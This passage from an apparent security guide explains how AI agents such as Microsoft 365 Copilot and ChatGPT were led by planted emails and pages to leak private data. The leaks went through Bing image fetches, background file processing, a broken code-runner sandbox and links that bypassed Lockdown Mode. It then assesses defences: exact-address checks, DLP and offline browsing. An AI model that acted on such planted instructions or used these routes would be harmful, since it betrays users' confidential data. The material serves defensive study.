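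Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the finding became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but "real-world" here means that researchers demonstrated it on a live product. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it to steal data.

The same type of policy failed again a year later. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the security company Varonis, reports that one click on a link could expose emails, meeting details, private files and sign-in codes through Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that the policy allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetched the attacker's address from Bing's own servers. Microsoft also had a safeguard that neutralised dangerous content in Copilot's answers, but it acted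 only after the browser had begun to display the answer and had already sent the request.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, lists SearchLeak as fully mitigated and not exploited, and requires no action from customers. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, nevertheless advises organisations to check that Copilot is fully patched and to review content security policies. Microsoft controls both the patch and the policy for Copilot itself, but customers can follow Varonis's advice to watch for unusual requests to Bing's image service, because those requests start in the employee's browser.

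On 3 December 2026 the team that discovered EchoLeak, now part of the security company Cato Networks, disclosed three more flaws in Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as zero-click attacks that begin with an email. As in ShadowLeak, the employee did not have to open the message. Any confidential information the employee was allowed to see was at risk.

One of the flaws used Bing again, this time without a click. The employee's browser loaded an image from Copilot's answer, and Microsoft's servers passed the data to an outside site. Antipov reports that Cato notified Microsoft of the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Within eleven weeks of the SearchLeak advisory, researchers had therefore found another way to get data out through Bing.

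Another flaw involved Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files that Copilot created in the company's online storage. In Cato's tests, Microsoft's servers processed such a file in the background and sent out confidential data one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. A customer's gateway could not have detected the outgoing request, and an inventory that lists only what the agent does during a conversation would also have omitted it.

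The remaining flaw, in Copilot's code runner, did not depend on a permitted site. According to Antipov, Microsoft's documentation guarantees that such sandboxes have no inbound or outbound network traffic. The researchers broke that isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Customers should therefore test closed networks as well as allowlists, since neither a setting nor documentation is proof that traffic is blocked.

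According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Microsoft fixed the code runner on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the Bing flaw on 15 November. It made all three repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Bing flaw stayed open for at least twelve weeks after Cato reported it. When Cato published its findings, two of the three entries in the public vulnerability register were still placeholders.

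Cato knew of no affected customers and no real attacks. According to the subheading of Faisal's article, Microsoft said that no customers were affected, but the body of the article reports only that Cato knew of none. Cato's statement is the weaker assurance, because an outside research team does not have Microsoft's records of every request its servers made.

Customers can ask a provider which services on its permitted list will fetch other addresses on request, and whether the list also covers background jobs and the files an agent creates. They can also ask whether the provider checks the exact address, as OpenAI does for some requests, because a site name alone does not show who receives the data.

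## Checking the exact web address

A domain allowlist permits every address on a listed site, including any that contain private data. An exact-address check is stricter because it covers the whole address the agent tries to open. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) describes such a check in ChatGPT.

### How an address can carry data

In the address `https://news.example/rail/strike-dates?from=newsletter`, the site name is `news.example`. The path, `/rail/strike-dates`, identifies a page on that site. The text after the question mark is the query, which normally gives the site a search term or a setting. When a browser opens the address, it sends the path and the query to the site. Whoever writes the address can put any text in either part, and many sites return the same page even if they don't recognise the query.

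Websites commonly record the addresses that visitors request, so an attacker who runs a site can collect the data from its log, as in ShadowLeak. OpenAI notes that the request may happen in the background, for example when the agent previews a link.

OpenAI considered limiting ChatGPT to well-known sites but decided this was not enough, partly because of redirects. People also use far more sites than a short list can cover, so a strict list would cause frequent false alarms.

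### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records their addresses, much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, ChatGPT looks for that exact address in the crawler's records. The agent can open the address if it is there. Otherwise, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning and waits for a decision.

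The rule works because the crawler's records are independent of the conversation. If a misled agent adds an employee's name to an address, almost certainly nobody has published the resulting address, so the crawler won't have recorded it. The check works without identifying the name as private or determining why the agent requested the page. This is an advantage over software that searches for sensitive content, which can miss data that an attacker has disguised.

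The rule also makes redirects less dangerous. A recorded address may still forward the agent to an attacker's site, but the agent's request contains no private text for the first site to pass on. A similar check would probably have stopped the leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot through Bing, because an address containing an employee's confidential data would not have been in a public index.

### Three requests

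Suppose an employee called Maria asks the mailbox assistant to summarise her email and check a message about a rail strike.

The assistant tries to open a public article at `https://news.example/rail/strike-dates`. The crawler has already recorded this address because the newspaper's front page links to it, so the assistant opens the article without a warning. The newspaper learns only that someone using ChatGPT wanted to read it.

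Suppose the assistant tries to open a page on the same site with a personal detail in the address, `https://news.example/rail/strike-dates?reader=maria-lopez`. An allowlist containing `news.example` would permit this request. The request fails OpenAI's rule because the crawler has never recorded the address with Maria's name in it. The assistant must use another source, or Maria must approve the request. The result is the same whether a stranger's email misled the assistant or the assistant added the name by mistake.

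**An address the user typed.** Maria enters the address of a page that a colleague put online an hour ago. The crawler hasn't recorded it, but the assistant can probably open it anyway. The security researcher Johann Rehberger writes in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on Embrace The Red, that as far as he understands, ChatGPT treats an address in a user's message as safe for the rest of that chat. If the assistant later added something to the address, the new address would have to pass the check itself.

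The exception for typed addresses is reasonable because Maria has chosen to contact that site. The exception is less safe if she pastes a long link from a stranger's message without reading it.

### The guarantee and its limits

OpenAI says its safeguards are meant to stop an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself when fetching resources". This guarantee does not cover a leak that the user approves after a warning, or data sent in a form, an uploaded file or a message through a connector.

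OpenAI also does not promise that a page the agent opens is trustworthy. A page in the public index can still contain planted instructions, so a page that passes the check may mislead the agent. OpenAI describes the rule as one layer of defence, alongside model training, monitoring and continued attempts by its own testers to break the system.

OpenAI gives the technical details in an accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. According to Rehberger, OpenAI acknowledges in the paper that some leakage remains, because an agent's choice of which public addresses to open can itself reveal a little information. The risk is small for a long document but greater for a short secret such as a sign-in code. To reduce it, Rehberger suggests that ChatGPT could reuse a saved copy of a page for a few minutes or refuse to open the same address twice in one session.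 He had not checked whether OpenAI already does either. Both ideas resemble Lampson's advice on channels that are impractical to close.

The rule also assumes that public addresses rarely contain private data. OpenAI says only that such an address is "much less likely" to contain the user's data. In *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) looked for exceptions among 6,094,475 addresses that they collected in early 2025 from link-scanning services, a web archive and sites where people paste text. They flagged 12,331 addresses, or about 0.2 percent, as potential exposures. These included 26 live password-reset links, 83 keys for online services and 12 open sessions for signing documents.

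When the researchers checked flagged addresses by hand, 10 to 15 percent were false alarms in most categories. They also deliberately searched for sites and terms associated with sensitive data, so the 0.2 percent figure is not an estimate for the web as a whole.

Some of these addresses become public because of security software. Ramadan and colleagues explain that email providers and company gateways often forward suspicious links to scanning services, which may then publish them. *When Security Becomes a Risk Factor* (Theobald, 2026) describes a separate study of scanning services by Ali Mustafa and colleagues, who also found that publishing scanned links can expose users' data. A customer should check whether its email filter or gateway submits links to a service that makes them public.

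These findings weaken OpenAI's rule only slightly. Any data in a public address is already exposed, and if a misled agent adds new data to the address, it will fail the check. But opening some addresses can cause other problems. For example, an agent that opens an active document-signing link might reach a contract that its user has no right to see.

### How OpenAI arrived at the rule

Rehberger reported to OpenAI in early 2023 that images in ChatGPT's answers could leak data, and he recalls that OpenAI showed little interest in fixing the problem. He reported the same flaw in Bing Chat to Microsoft, which restricted image loading in May of that year.

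OpenAI introduced its first check in December 2023. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, explains that ChatGPT began using an OpenAI service to check whether an image was safe before displaying it. Willison thought this "half-baked" and would have expected OpenAI to block all images from outside sites. The iPhone app did not yet have the check, and Rehberger found that the Mac app lacked it too. Outsiders did not know how the service classified addresses as safe, but Rehberger worked out parts of the process and presented ways round it at a security conference in 2024.

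After ShadowLeak, OpenAI prohibited ChatGPT from altering web addresses. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that ChatGPT would open an address only as it had received it, even when told to add to it. Radware's researchers then found a way to get data out without altering any address, an attack they named ZombieAgent.

ZombieAgent put at risk data in services connected to ChatGPT, such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, as well as the user's past chats and the personal details in ChatGPT's memory. As with ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, where the customer could not see it leave. Radware also showed that the leak could continue in later conversations.

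Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles security reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack and forwarded the report to OpenAI on 30 September. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report.

*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (Goodin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat. The earlier rule blocked only addresses that ChatGPT had changed. The new rule also blocks addresses that an attacker made up for one attack, because they were not public beforehand.

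It isn't clear when OpenAI began to use its index in each part of ChatGPT. Rehberger dates the stronger check to around August 2025, yet ZombieAgent still worked in late September. The check may not yet have covered links from email. Rehberger warns that developers at a large company may not know about a safeguard or may not build it into every feature.

Goodin argues that AI companies tend to block the latest attack without fixing the underlying weakness. Pascal Geenens of Radware likewise calls such guardrails a quick fix. That criticism applies more to the ban on altering addresses than to the current rule, which does not depend on recognising a particular attack. But like any outbound control, the current rule does not prevent prompt injection itself.

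There is little public evidence about how many leaks the rule prevents. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier, because ChatGPT refuses to follow the planted instructions. *The Framing Gap* (2026) compares ChatGPT with a model that developers use through OpenAI's API. Planted text made the API model leak a secret in up to 100 percent of trials, whereas ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials. The researchers could not inspect ChatGPT's internals and do not attribute the difference to any one safeguard. Even if the trials were independent, zero leaks in 48 would be consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6 percent.

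The same study shows why a fixed check is useful alongside written instructions. A confidentiality policy that told the model not to reveal the secret "in any form" cut the leak rate from 31.9 percent to zero. With a policy that listed specific forbidden behaviours but omitted that general phrase, the rate was 48.8 percent. An exact-address check covers fewer kinds of leak than a policy can, but its result does not depend on how the model interprets the wording.

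### Pages that fail the check

Many harmless pages are missing from a public index. The crawler may not have visited a new page yet. It cannot record a page that requires a sign-in, and it is unlikely to find a document whose owner has shared the link with only a few people. Personalised pages are often missing too, because their addresses contain an order number, a search term or a code that identifies the visit.

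Site owners can also keep pages out of an index. OpenAI lets them refuse its search crawler, and a change to their crawler instructions can take about 24 hours to affect search results. OpenAI has not said in its posts about the address check whether that crawler supplies the index, but an index built by any crawler that respects such refusals will be missing pages.

How much this control hinders an agent therefore depends on the agent's work. An assistant that checks facts against established news sites will seldom need unrecorded addresses, but an agent that tracks parcels or compares train fares will need them constantly, because the pages it opens often have a reference number or travel date in the address.

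When an address fails this check, OpenAI may show a warning, headed "Check this link is safe", that the link is unverified and that opening it may share data from the conversation with another site. The warning includes the address, which the user can copy or open. OpenAI advises users who notice something wrong not to open the link and to ask for another source or a summary instead.

Frequent warnings can cause warning fatigue, the habit NVIDIA describes of approving requests without reading them. OpenAI uses this as an argument against strict allowlists, but it also applies to OpenAI's own rule. OpenAI gives no figures for how often its warning appears or how many users proceed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule causes less fatigue than an allowlist would.

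People who work mainly with private or personalised pages will probably see the most warnings. Nearly all of these will be for pages they need, so approving them will usually be correct. This makes it easy to approve a harmful request out of habit, particularly if the address is long and the private data in it is hard to spot. In March 2026 OpenAI described a more helpful warning that shows the user the information the agent would send, which is easier to judge than a raw address.

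Telling the agent to find another source avoids the warning and is the better choice whenever another source would do. It also suits an agent that works unattended. Before a wider rollout, a customer could have a few employees use the agent for their normal work, then count how many warnings they received and how many they approved. If they approved almost all of them, the warning probably gives little protection.

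### Who can run the check

OpenAI's rule is practical only with a very large index. If the index covered a small part of the web, most ordinary pages would fail the check and users would see constant warnings. The operator also has to keep crawling the web to add new pages. Few customers could build and maintain such an index themselves.

A company could not simply use its own record of the web addresses employees have visited. Those addresses come from employees' activity and may contain their names, searches or document links, so the record would lack the independence that makes OpenAI's index useful. The company also could not apply the check to a server-side tool, because the tool's requests never cross the company's network.

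A customer that runs its own agent can build a small version of this check if the agent needs only a few sites. The support-ticket agent, for instance, could have a list of the exact addresses of the documentation pages it uses. Many sites publish a list of their pages for search engines, which would make the customer's list easier to build. Someone would still have to update it when the site changed.

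Anthropic uses a different rule. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Claude's page-fetching tool can open only an exact address that the user entered or that Claude's search tool returned. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to check each address against a separate list of everything a crawler has seen, though the search tool still relies on an index of the web.

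Until 2026 the tool could also open links it found in pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul showed that this exception could leak a user's name, home city and employer, which Claude remembered from earlier conversations. The requests left from Anthropic's servers, so the customer could not have seen them. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by removing the exception. Claude can now follow a link from one page to another only if the search tool returns the address or the user enters it. OpenAI's rule allows an agent to follow links it finds in pages if the crawler has recorded them.

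OpenAI calls its check Safe Url. It covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. OpenAI takes a similar approach in Canvas, a ChatGPT workspace for writing and code, and in ChatGPT apps, where programs run in a sandbox that can detect unexpected communication and ask the user for consent.

OpenAI's two posts do not mention Codex cloud or ChatGPT's calls to connectors. Customers should therefore ask OpenAI whether the check covers each tool in their inventory, and whether it works in the desktop and mobile apps, which lacked the first image check.

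## Inspecting what the agent sends

OpenAI's address check doesn't cover private data that an agent puts in a form, an uploaded file or a message sent through a connector. Data loss prevention (DLP) software can, because it examines the content of a transfer as well as its destination. If the mailbox assistant tries to post an employee's bank details to a website, a DLP rule can stop it even when the site is on the allowlist. This works only if the software classifies the details as sensitive and runs at a point where it can read them.

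### How DLP recognises sensitive data

Many kinds of private data have a fixed format that software can search for. In Purview, Microsoft's data protection product, a pattern rule looks for a main value, such as a nine-digit US Social Security number, and can require supporting evidence nearby. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* gives the example of a date of birth within 250 characters. More evidence raises the match's confidence level. An administrator who acts only on high-confidence matches gets the fewest false alarms but misses the most real data. Also acting on low-confidence matches has the opposite effect.

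Some numbers also contain a check digit. Software checks payment card numbers with the Luhn test, which doubles every second digit, starting with the one before last, adds up all the resulting digits and checks that the total is divisible by ten. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a rule that accepts 14 to 19 digits if they pass the test, and ignores numbers reserved for testing. One in ten random numbers also passes, so a long order number can be mistaken for a card number. Formats without a check digit are even easier to confuse with ordinary text. Microsoft describes false matches on nine-digit test numbers and on phone numbers in email signatures.

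Exact data matching looks for the customer's own records. The customer uploads a table of values such as account numbers in the form of hashes (codes computed from the values), so the service never holds the originals. The software hashes the text it scans and compares the results with the table. According to Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types*, the table can have up to 100 million rows and the customer can refresh it daily. A random order number will rarely match, but a legitimate message to an account holder about their own account will. The main value must also follow a pattern that the software can already find, so the method doesn't suit meeting notes or strategy papers.

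A document fingerprint recognises a standard form. The customer uploads a blank form, such as a patent application, and the software stores a hash of its wording and looks for documents that contain the same text. An administrator can require an exact match or accept a partial one, from 30 to 90 percent of the text. According to Microsoft, the method misses password-protected files, image-only files and documents that lack some of the form's original text. Converting a file to PDF or adding a header can prevent an exact match. False positives are also likely, because a blank copy of the form matches even though it contains nothing private.

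Sensitivity labels let DLP rules work without recognising content. An employee or a program labels a file "Confidential", and the rules act on that label. This covers material with no fixed format, but only if it is labelled correctly. If employees label everything confidential, the rules will block harmless files too. The label is attached to the file or email, so a sentence that an agent copies into a web form may arrive without one.

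Trained classifiers learn from examples to recognise kinds of documents, such as contracts or medical reports. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) compared 48 patterns with a language model trained for the task. The patterns classified 52.7 percent of the test documents correctly, and the model 95.0 percent. The patterns did fairly well on passwords and keys, at 84 percent against the model's 96, but identified none of the confidential documents, while the model identified them all. The paper tested the system it introduced, so a customer should expect lower accuracy on its own files. A classifier can also mistake a public document for a private one of the same kind, since a published contract reads much like a secret one.

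Passwords and access keys often look like random characters, so some software measures how evenly a string's characters are distributed (its Shannon entropy) and flags high scores. Many harmless strings also score highly. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) found that such tests flag identifiers for versions of code, and even long runs of ordinary words. Web addresses often contain similar codes, so this test is especially prone to false alarms when an agent browses the web. Software that looks for patterns typical of secrets also raises false alarms. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) checked all ten alerts that one scanner raised on four open-source projects and found that all were false. Most came from an example address in the documentation.

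### Where inspection can happen

Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, explain how a company's proxy inspects TLS traffic. The company installs its own certificate authority on employees' devices, so their browsers accept certificates that the proxy issues. When an employee opens a site, the proxy presents a certificate it has made for that site, decrypts the request and examines it. It then forwards the request to the site over a new encrypted connection.

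However much of the company's traffic the proxy decrypts, a server-side tool's requests never reach it.

The provider's tool layer, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, is a better place to inspect those requests because it holds the full address, the form fields and the text of each connector message before encryption. The customer depends on the provider to run the check and to offer a way to specify which data is sensitive. Exact matching would suit this arrangement because the customer could supply hashed records instead of the originals.

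A company can also inspect what its staff and applications send to the provider. Some products scan data already in cloud services through those services' own interfaces. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at PayPal through which more than 12,000 developers reach AI models from several providers. Applications connect directly to the gateway, so it can read their prompts without impersonating another site. When a use requires it, the gateway checks prompts with patterns and a detection model that PayPal hosts. It can block a prompt, remove the sensitive parts, or replace them with placeholders and later restore the originals. If the check can't finish, the gateway doesn't send the request.

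This kind of gateway keeps some data from reaching the provider. But if an agent finds private data in a connected mailbox and sends it out through the provider's browser, neither step passes through the gateway.

### The security cost of decrypting traffic

A proxy that decrypts traffic takes over the browser's job of securing the connection to the site. Durumeric and colleagues found that many products did this badly. They examined nearly eight billion connections to Firefox's update servers, a group of shopping sites and the network company Cloudflare, and detected interception by looking for connections whose encryption options didn't fit the browser in use. Proxies, antivirus programs and other software had intercepted 4.0 percent of the Firefox connections, and 97 percent of those intercepted had become less secure. For the shopping sites, 6.2 percent of connections were intercepted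 and 32 percent of those became less secure. For Cloudflare's US connections, the figures were 10.9 percent and 54 percent.

The researchers also tested twelve proxies made for companies. With their default settings, eleven exposed connections to known attacks. Five had severe flaws, such as failing to check a site's certificate properly, which could let an attacker impersonate the site.

They tested these products in early 2016, so the results are weak evidence about any product on sale now. The underlying protocol has improved since then. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, dropped weak encryption methods that several of the twelve proxies offered. In 2021 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the standard, formally retired TLS 1.0, the newest version that two of the proxies supported.

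When a proxy inspects encrypted traffic, the browser sees only the proxy's certificate and relies on the proxy to check the site's real one. A customer can test whether the proxy does this by visiting a test site with an expired or invalid certificate and confirming that the proxy refuses the connection. The customer should also consider who can read the proxy's logs, which may contain the private data that the inspection was meant to protect.

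### Purview's controls for Copilot

Microsoft's DLP controls for Microsoft 365 Copilot mostly restrict what the agent may process and do little to inspect what it sends. Microsoft documents three of the four controls in the table below, and *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) announces the fourth.

| Control | What triggers it | What Copilot does | Limits |
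|---|---|---|---|
| Block the prompt | Chosen types of sensitive data in the text an employee types | Gives no answer and runs no search | Does not scan uploaded files |
| Block web search | The same | Answers from permitted internal sources only | Does not scan uploaded files |
| Exclude labelled items | A chosen sensitivity label on a file or email | Leaves out the content, but may still cite the item | Does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025 |
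| Exclude outside email | A sender outside the organisation or from an untrusted domain | Does not use, summarise or refer to the email | Off by default and still in preview |

According to the documentation, label-based exclusion also applies only to files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services. A later change will extend this to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored elsewhere, including on the user's own device, according to itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, which reproduces a Microsoft notice.

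The first two controls guard against an employee's mistakes, such as typing a customer's card number into a prompt, but offer little protection against planted instructions. If Maria asks Copilot to summarise her inbox, her prompt contains nothing sensitive and passes both checks. The private data enters later, when Copilot reads her mail. Microsoft's description of the web search control mentions only the text of the prompt, so the control may not check search terms that Copilot writes after reading a confidential message.

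The other two controls act before data leaves, on two of Willison's conditions for theft. Excluding labelled items reduces the private data the agent can reach, and excluding outside email removes one source of untrusted text. Neither depends on recognising private data as it leaves. But an attacker's text could still arrive in a shared document or on a web page. Microsoft has postponed the general release of the outside-email control from January to June 2027.

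A fault in early 2026 showed that these exclusions can fail on the provider's side. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Copilot Chat summarised confidential messages in employees' Sent and Drafts folders. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft acknowledging that this happened even when the emails had a label and the customer had set up a DLP policy. The fault let Copilot, which a planted message might mislead, read emails that customers had tried to keep from it. It did not in itself open the emails to colleagues who lacked access, because Copilot works with the permissions of the person using it.

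Customers began reporting the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft started releasing a fix in early February. After receiving the fix in its own account, Office365ITPros tested it with a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" (*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, 2026). Copilot found the message but did not reveal its content. Any customer can and should repeat this test regularly, because the settings page would have looked correct throughout the fault.

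Administrators should also check what a policy does when it finds a match. Microsoft's default policy for Copilot starts in simulation mode, which only logs matches. Policy changes can take up to four hours to take effect. Purview may also offer fewer detection methods for Copilot than for other services. Microsoft's lists of services that support exact matching and fingerprints include email, Teams and SharePoint but not Copilot, so a customer who wants to use either method for Copilot should test it first.

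### When the model rewords the data

Patterns, hashes and fingerprints all compare characters. If a language model expresses a fact in other words or another form, the characters no longer match, but the recipient can still learn the fact. This can happen even when no attacker is trying to avoid detection, because agents routinely summarise and translate text, which replaces the original wording.

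Removing names and numbers doesn't always hide who a text is about. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tested text in which the context identifies someone, such as a description of a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor. A small language model judged that 95 percent of 20 samples identified the person or organisation before any redaction, and that the same share still did after software had removed names or recognisable patterns. After another model had also reworded the text, it judged that all of them did. The test was very small, but the reason for the failure is general. The identifying relationships were also what the user needed help with, so removing them would have made the request useless.

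Microsoft's *Define what the policy detects* advises that adding conditions about context often works better than tightening detection patterns when content has been rewritten or summarised. For example, a rule might apply only when an agent writes to a service outside the company. Tools can also track where data came from, which depends less on its wording.

A common proposal is to have a second model judge the meaning of each request. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) tested this on prompts for coding agents. The customer describes sensitive data in a plain-language policy of about 100 lines. A model reads the policy and then the prompt, and decides whether to allow the prompt, block it or send it for review. An error, or a delay of more than ten seconds, counts as a block.

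In the main test, PolicyGuard stopped 355 of 368 sensitive prompts (96.5 percent) and wrongly stopped 3.0 percent of the harmless ones. The results depended heavily on the model. With the same policy, three other models caught between 64.1 and 89.7 percent of the sensitive prompts and wrongly stopped between 1.8 and 14.7 percent of the harmless ones. The best-performing model typically took about 0.7 seconds per prompt, and 2.4 seconds or more for one prompt in twenty, which would noticeably slow an agent that makes dozens of requests.

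The test also covered what users type, not what agents send. A web request may contain only a few words, with little to show whether they are private. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so the attacker can try to mislead it too. PolicyGuard instructs its model to treat everything in the prompt as material to classify, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that injection remains a concern.

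Developers can combine a model with simpler methods. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) used patterns to find possible passwords and keys, then a model to discard the false matches. This reduces false alarms but can't recover anything the patterns missed. *AgentLeak* (2026), a test of privacy leaks between cooperating agents, searches for planted markers and known formats, then uses a model to look for paraphrases. On English test data, the model missed 7.4 percent of leaks with a false-alarm rate under 5 percent. A second model therefore improves detection where wording varies, but its false alarms become a serious problem when almost all traffic is harmless.

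### False alarms when leaks are rare

Suppose a customer's agents make one million requests, 100 of which are leaks, and the inspection software catches 90 percent of leaks and wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of harmless requests. These numbers are invented, but a supplier could reasonably advertise such rates as good. A large company could also reach one million requests quickly, since PayPal's gateway handles millions a day.

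The software flags 90 leaks and misses 10. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 0.5 percent. Only 90 of the roughly 5,090 alerts, or 1.8 percent, are for real leaks.

If the software blocks every request it flags, it stops 90 leaks and about one in 200 harmless requests. That error rate may be tolerable for a single request, since the agent can often use another source, but it is more disruptive over a long task. If the errors are independent, an agent that makes 40 requests has about an 18 percent chance of at least one wrongful block.

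If the software only raises alerts, no work stops, but all 100 leaks go through. Staff then have to read roughly 57 alerts for every real leak they find, which would take more than 420 hours in total at five minutes per alert. Microsoft warns that too many false alarms make staff more likely to overlook a genuine one. Alerts are still useful when someone can limit the damage afterwards, for instance by cancelling a leaked password before the thief uses it, but they can't undo the leak of a document such as a contract.

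The customer can improve these figures without better software by inspecting fewer harmless requests. An allowlist refuses requests to unknown sites, and an exact-address check can clear requests for pages whose addresses were already public. The software then mainly examines forms, uploads, connector messages and unrecorded addresses. The table uses the same detection rates and assumes that all 100 leaks are among the remaining requests.

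| Requests inspected | Leaks caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 90 | About 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 90 | About 500 | 15% |
| 20,000 | 90 | About 100 | 47% |

With 20,000 requests, staff would read about two alerts for each real leak, and blocking would interrupt about 100 harmless requests instead of 5,000.

The same arithmetic applies to a second model. At PolicyGuard's rates, a million requests would produce about 30,000 false alarms, and only about one alert in 310 would be real. Narrowing the traffic to 20,000 requests first would reduce the false alarms to about 600, and 14 percent of alerts would be real. It would also reduce cost and delay, because the model would have far fewer decisions to make.

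The table's figures are too favorable in two ways. The software never examines a request that the earlier control clears, even if the request contains a leak. Requests to a permitted site should therefore still be inspected if that site can pass data on. The remaining requests may also cause false alarms more often than average, because forms and messages contain more names and numbers than page visits do. If the software wrongly flagged 2 percent of the harmless requests in the last row, it would raise about 400 false alarms, and only 18 percent of its alerts would be real.

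The customer can also reduce false alarms by acting only when a transfer contains several matches. Microsoft suggests a higher minimum count where small amounts of sensitive data don't matter. That works for detecting the theft of a customer list, but an attacker may want only a single password or sign-in code, so rules for credentials should act on one match. Before turning on blocking, the customer can run each rule in simulation mode on the agents' normal traffic and count how many harmless requests it would have stopped.

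## Closing outbound access while private data is in use

Allowlists, exact-address checks and DLP all screen requests one at a time, and any of them can let a harmful one through. The strictest alternative is to cut off all outbound access while an agent is working with private data. This removes the need to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it also blocks the harmless ones, including many that the user needs.

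### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT offers this choice as an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves. OpenAI designed it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users don't need it.

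The most important restriction is that, when browsing, ChatGPT can read only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. If a planted email tells ChatGPT to open an address containing Maria's bank details, ChatGPT can look for it only among the stored copies, and the attacker's server receives nothing. This is stricter than the exact-address check, which still lets an agent contact live sites and reveal a little information through its choice of pages.

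OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, lists these further restrictions:

- Deep Research and agent mode are off.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, though users can still upload images and generate new ones.
- Users cannot let code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas connect to the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, but it can work on files the user uploads.

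Several of these measures block routes that researchers have used. ShadowLeak sent data out through Deep Research, and many of the leaks through users' browsers used images in answers to carry the data.

Stored pages are a poor substitute for the live web in some tasks. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that pages may be missing, incomplete or out of date. OpenAI does not promise to refresh any given page by a set time, and the results may not show when it copied a page. An assistant checking whether tomorrow's trains are running could therefore rely on last week's timetable. A stored page can also contain planted instructions, which may still distort the answer.

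Some workspaces can use offline search without the rest of Lockdown Mode. Most other features then work as before, so the two settings are not equivalent.

Lockdown Mode does not change Codex's network access. A developer who turns it on in ChatGPT could still run Codex with unrestricted internet access, so Codex needs its own network limits. The mode also does not change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing, so private details that ChatGPT saves to memory from a chat with the mode on could be available in a later chat with it off.

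Personal accounts and managed workspaces differ most in how they treat apps, OpenAI's name for connectors. On personal and self-serve Business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks write actions in apps and live access to outside services when these conflict with its protections. Users turn the mode on in the security settings and can turn it off for a single chat. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, turning on Developer Mode also turns Lockdown Mode off.

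In a managed workspace, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people to it. If another role grants something that this role restricts, the restriction applies. The mode doesn't automatically disable every app, because some companies depend on them. The administrator chooses which apps and actions stay available, so a company account with many apps enabled could have more ways for data to leave than a personal account in the same mode.

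OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode stops every leak, and names apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported on 5 November that the security company Check Point had found a flaw that let chat data out despite the mode, and that OpenAI had fixed it on 18 September.

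### When an approved write is the leak

OpenAI rates the actions an agent can take through apps to help administrators decide which apps to leave on. The last column gives the main way each action could contribute to a leak.

| Action | OpenAI's rating | How it could contribute to a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing through an untrusted app | High risk | The app's operator may misuse what it receives |
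| Writing through a trusted app when it is unclear who can see the result, or many people can | High risk | An attacker may be among the readers |
| Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Medium risk | Someone may later widen access |
| Reading from a trusted app | Medium risk | The agent gains private data that could leave by another route |
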